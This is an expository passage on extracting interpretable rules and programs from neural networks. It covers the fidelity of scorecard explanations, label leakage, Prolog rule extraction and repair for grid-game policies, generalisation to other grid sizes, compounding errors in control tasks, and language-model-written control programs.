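The scorecard's margin is the distance of its total from zero. A wrong signal moves the total by that signal's weight. The move is adverse if it goes towards the opposite decision and favourable if it goes the other way. The margin after all the mistakes, measured in the direction of the original decision, is

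new margin = old margin + favourable changes − adverse changes.

If the adverse changes add up to less than the old margin, the new margin must be positive and the decision survives.

Suppose a scorecard computes the total −0.5 + 2a + b − c from three signals, a, b and c. In the classifier, only a is on, so the total is 1.5 and the answer is "yes".

| Reader's mistakes | Adverse changes | Favourable changes | New total | Answer |
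|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on c | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Misses a | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| Misses a, turns on b | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The last row shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The adverse changes exceed the margin of 1.5, but a favourable mistake partly offsets them.

With the reader trained only on signals, the condition held for 83.9% of the test texts, and the scorecard's decision stayed the same for 88.2%. With the other reader, the figures were 86.5% and 87.9%. The condition explains why decisions stayed the same in these tests, but nobody can use it to check a new text without the classifier, because calculating the margin requires the classifier's signals.

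Each changed decision either brings the scorecard into agreement with the classifier, which Gao and colleagues call a correction, or makes it disagree, which they call a harm. The change in fidelity is the share of corrections minus the share of harms. Fidelity rises by 2.2 points (7.0% − 4.8%) for the reader trained only on signals and by 4.4 points (8.3% − 3.9%) for the reader also trained on verdicts.

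Sarcasm is the most extreme case. With the classifier's own signals, the scorecard disagreed with the classifier on 25.0% of headlines. Using the reader trained on verdicts corrected the disagreement on 20.8% of headlines but introduced new disagreements on another 6.5%. The scorecard's weights had not changed, so the improvement must have come from what the reader put into the signals.

### Verdicts that leak into the signals

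Gao and colleagues found that when the reader's mistakes changed the total, they usually moved it towards the classifier's verdict. This happened in 86.1% of cases for the reader trained only on signals and 91.0% for the other reader. In the tweet that calls *Twilight* "soooo bad", the reader trained only on signals missed the positive signal "amazing" and turned on seven extra negative signals, which moved the total from −2.255 to −8.782. The answer was still "negative", but the reasons on the scorecard no longer matched those found in the classifier.

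This resembles a known problem with concept bottleneck models, networks trained to predict a set of named concepts and then base their answer on those concepts alone. The concept predictions can carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the concepts, which researchers call label leakage. For example, a model might assign a bone spur a probability of 0.62 in patients it predicts are seriously ill and 0.58 in others. The answer would then depend on that small difference, although a reader of the explanation would see "bone spur" in both cases.

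J-Miner's readers round every signal to on or off, which prevents leakage through small differences in probability. But 16 yes/no signals have 65,536 combinations, and two are enough to transmit a verdict. Suppose a reader ignored the individual signals, predicted whether the classifier would label a comment toxic, and turned on either all the signals with positive weights or all the ones with negative weights. The scorecard would agree with the classifier whenever the reader's prediction was right. It would still print 16 named reasons, even though the reader had made the decision.

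The actual readers are less extreme, since their signals do resemble the classifier's. However, an F1 of 0.69 is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a reader can score that high on some signals using only the classifier's verdict. For example, if the two classes are equally common and a signal is on for 60% of the texts that the classifier calls toxic and 10% of the others, a reader that turns the signal on for exactly the toxic texts has an F1 of 0.71. Reporting this verdict-only score for each signal would show how much the readers have learned beyond the verdict.

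A more favourable explanation is that a reader may remove noise from the classifier's signals and so give the scorecard better evidence. The signals are rough because a word counts as on if it ranks third at any position and off if it never ranks higher than fourth. Removing this noise could explain why even the reader trained only on signals raised fidelity, although Gao and colleagues also used agreement with the classifier to choose which version of that reader to keep. We could separate the two explanations by looking at which words' signals differ between a reader and the classifier. If the reader mostly removes noise, these should be words that only just made or missed the top three, whereas a reader that mostly passes on the verdict should also turn on words that ranked far lower.

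A further control would train the reader the same way for a scorecard with 16 randomly chosen signals. If that system also reached about 93%, J-Miner's selection of signals would contribute little once the reader was trained.

Leakage would also make the scorecard harder to edit. A moderator might delete "bad" from the sentiment scorecard to see which tweets depended on it. This could change the answer for the *Twilight* tweet if the scorecard used the classifier's own signals, but the reader's signals include seven other negative entries that push in the same direction, so the deletion would probably have much less effect.

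Gao and colleagues distinguish agreement on verdicts from recovery of the signals, and they treat the standalone system as a test of how stable the rule is. They report no test of that system on texts from a new source, so we don't know whether the scorecard helps when the reader processes unfamiliar language. The plain student would be the right comparison there too. If the system with the scorecard kept its fidelity on comments from another website and the plain student did not, that would be evidence that the rule helps.

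### Students that do not match their teachers

The plain student still disagrees with the classifier on 7.2% of texts. Stanton and colleagues' students did not fully match their teachers even when they had the same architecture, so the plain student's size may not be the cause. The researchers attribute much of the gap in their experiments to optimisation, because weights that match the teacher exist but training does not reach them.

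Exact conversion calculates the program from the weights, but a reader or a student has to be trained and can fail to match the classifier for reasons unrelated to whether its knowledge fits into a rule. A fidelity of 93.3% is therefore easier to interpret beside the plain student's 92.8% than beside 100%. Both systems learned from only about 2,000 texts on most tasks. The classifier could label as many more as the researchers wanted, and training on those would probably bring both systems closer to it.

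One program can have higher fidelity than another but lower gold accuracy, so the choice between them depends on what the program is for. Predicting or auditing the classifier requires the one with higher fidelity. If the only goal is to filter spam well, the one with higher gold accuracy is better, even if it often disagrees with the classifier.

### A game-playing network rewritten in Prolog

A July 2026 study makes this choice openly. Its source networks, called policies, play simple games. Each policy receives a description of the current situation and chooses a move, so it classifies situations by action. The researcher rewrote trained policies in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules.

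In the main game, a player moves around a small grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. The player has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal in the other room. The player earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step, and later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. The game has 16,944 reachable situations, few enough for a computer to work through them all.

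The extraction method records the network's most probable move in every situation and then builds an ordered list of rules. Each rule has a move and up to three conditions. The method favors rules that apply to many situations and usually match the network's move, and it gives more weight to situations that come up often in play. A default rule covers the remaining situations. The program plays the move given by the first rule that applies.

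The researcher wrote the vocabulary of conditions by hand. Some are simple, such as "the player is carrying the key". Others depend on a search routine that finds the shortest path to an object and returns the next step along it. The extraction method selects and orders the conditions but cannot add new ones.

The method extracted six-rule programs from fully trained networks. In all 15 training runs, the program reached the goal every time and achieved the best possible score. It disagreed with the network's most probable move about 5% of the time, weighted by how often the network visits each situation. Copying the network exactly in those situations would have lowered the score.

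### Repairs checked by exact calculation

The researcher also stopped training 15 networks early, which left them weak. When such a network always took its most probable move, it reached the goal only about 70% of the time. The programs extracted from these networks were weak too. In 10 of the 15 runs, the program scored worse than the network did when it chose moves at random according to its own probabilities.

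A repair procedure then edited each program by adding, reordering or deleting rules. It kept an edit only if the program's expected score rose by at least a fixed amount. To calculate that score exactly, it used the fact that the value of a situation is the reward for the next move plus 0.99 times the expected value of the situation that follows. For all situations together, this gives

v = r + 0.99 P v,

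where v lists the values, r lists the rewards for the program's moves, and P gives the probability of passing from each situation to each other one. This is a system of linear equations with one solution, so luck in a few test games cannot make a bad edit look good.

The procedure must also stop eventually, because no program can exceed the best possible score. For example, if the best score is 0.81, a program starts at 0.60, and every edit has to add at least 0.01, there can be at most 21 edits. In practice, two edits were enough. After repair, all 15 programs reached the goal every time and scored higher than their source networks. Fourteen had the best possible score of 0.8122, and the other had 0.8108.

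The repairs slightly reduced fidelity. The typical program disagreed with the network's most probable move 29.2% of the time before the repairs and 31.5% afterwards. The researcher therefore describes the result as a repaired program rather than a faithful copy. It plays better than the network but predicts the network's next move poorly.

We also can't credit the network with all of the program's knowledge. The hand-written search routine already solves the hardest part of the game, finding a way around the walls. A useful control would start the repair procedure from a single default rule, without using any network. If the procedure reached the best score just as quickly, the network would have contributed little.

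The strongest kind of evidence for reuse comes from a small experiment in which another system read the rules and improved them. The researcher showed Claude three of the weak programs and asked it to find the fault. Claude noticed that the rule for walking to the key had an unnecessary condition about the door, which left a player without the key stuck when next to the door. It proposed four edits across the three programs. All four passed the exact calculation, and each program reached the best possible score. The automatic search had needed to evaluate between 57 and 98 candidates per program to reach that score.

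This fault would be much harder to find in a list of weights. But the experiment involved only three programs, and the game is simple enough that Claude could probably have written a good program from scratch. Comparing the repairs with programs that Claude wrote without seeing the extracted rules would show how much those rules helped.

The repair method also depends on knowing the game completely. For a text classifier, the nearest equivalent would be to keep an edit only if it raised accuracy on labelled examples. These can't cover every possible text, so the measured accuracy would be as uncertain as any test-set result. Each repair would also make the program less a description of the classifier and more a model fitted to the labels.

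### Nine rules on grids of other sizes

The study's test on new kinds of input used a similar game with a key and a door. The researcher trained networks on an 8 × 8 grid, extracted programs on that grid, and then ran them without changes on smaller and larger ones. The typical Prolog program had nine rules. The program from one run had eight, which in plain words are:

```
if a path to the goal is open:               take the next step on it
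else if facing the key:                      pick it up
else if facing the door and holding the key: open the door
else if facing the door:                     open the door
else if there is a path to the key:          take the next step on it
else if there is a path to the door:         take the next step on it
else if the way ahead is blocked:            turn right
else:                                        try to open a door
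```

A person can check this program and simplify it. The third rule is redundant, because the fourth gives the same action whenever the third applies. We can therefore delete the third rule and know, without running anything, that the program's behaviour won't change.

For comparison, the researcher extracted decision trees with two tree-learning methods. Some trees tested the same kind of conditions as the Prolog program, such as whether the player faces the key. Others tested absolute coordinates, such as whether the player's column is at least 5. The table shows average scores over the middle half of the 15 runs, given as a range where the two methods differ.

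| | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (used for extraction) | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog program | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Trees with relative conditions | 0.947–0.948 | 0.968–0.969 | 0.968–0.979 |
| Trees with coordinates | 0 | 0.505–0.612 | 0 |

The trees with coordinates failed completely on the other grids, because column 5 means something different when the grid changes size. They were also much larger, typically with 359 or 387 leaves, because they had to list positions one by one.

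Trees with relative conditions did as well on new grids as the Prolog program, so the success comes from the vocabulary of relative conditions rather than from Prolog or ordered rules. The source network could also handle new grids, so extraction only preserved that ability. Fidelity to the network was a poor predictor of how well a program would do on new grids. On the original grid, the Prolog program agreed with the network in 90.7% of situations and the trees in about 98.7%, yet they did about equally well on the new ones.

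### High fidelity and poor play

A program can also have high fidelity and still perform poorly. The researcher applied the method to CartPole, a task in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. One set of programs had nine rules and agreed with the network in about 90% of situations, but scored only about 210 points to the network's 490 or so and almost never completed the task. A small mistake tilts the pole slightly and creates a situation the network would rarely have reached, where the program is more likely to make another mistake.

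There is a mathematical limit on the damage, but it is too loose to help. Let ε be the share of disagreements, weighted by how often the network visits each situation, let R be the largest possible reward or penalty for one step, and let γ be the factor that discounts later rewards. The program's score can fall short of the network's by at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)².

In the game with two rooms, R and γ are both 0.99. With 5% disagreement, the formula allows a loss of 990 points, although no player can score more than 1. The researcher derives a tighter limit that weights each disagreement by how much it matters. For the fully trained networks, this limit equals the true difference of 0.073. But calculating it requires the value of every situation under the program, and those values already include the program's exact score.

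On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, programs fitted only to games the network played crashed, with scores between −467 and −240. Their fidelity rose as the rules became finer, but they kept crashing. A partial remedy is to let the program play, record what the network would do in the situations the program reaches, and fit the rules again. The best programs then averaged 155, compared with 221 for the network, and had about 300 rules.

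The remaining gap is partly due to the form of the rules. Each condition compares one measurement with a threshold, so the rules can only approximate a slanted boundary between two moves with a staircase. If each of d measurements is divided into B intervals, the error along the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the number of steps grows in proportion to B^(d − 1). LunarLander has eight measurements, so halving the error could require 2⁷, or 128, times as many steps. The extracted programs grew much more slowly than this worst case, but they did not match the network's performance.

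Most classifiers' outputs don't affect their next input, so their mistakes don't build up in this way. A classifier inside a larger process can still have this problem, for example when a bank's loan decisions determine which customers appear in its later data.

### Programs chosen by their score alone

A program that only needs to be useful doesn't have to imitate a network's decisions. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write and revise programs for 27 control tasks, including CartPole and LunarLander. The language model proposes a program, the program attempts the task, and the model uses the results to propose changes. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The finished program runs without the language model.

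On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204, and those revised by Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.728. The best set of trained networks averaged 0.656. The programs' advantage was larger on tasks with a fixed list of moves (0.864 against 0.733) than on tasks with continuous controls such as motor force (0.633 against 0.608). The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and each learned from a single training run of at most a million steps, so larger networks or longer training might have closed the gap.

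Zheng and colleagues call this distillation because it turns knowledge held in the language model's weights into code. They also point out that a program can outperform its teacher just by being faster. In a pole-balancing task, for example, a language model may find the right move too late to stop the pole from falling. Speed is a good practical reason to want an explicit program, regardless of how closely the program matches its teacher.

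The selection uses only the task score, which does not show where the program's knowledge came from. The language model may have remembered a standard controller for balancing a pole, or it may have found a new one by trial and error during the revisions. To measure what came from the language model's weights, we could compare its first proposal, written before any feedback, with the final program. We could also have a simple random search make the revisions, with the same number of attempts, and compare the resulting scores.
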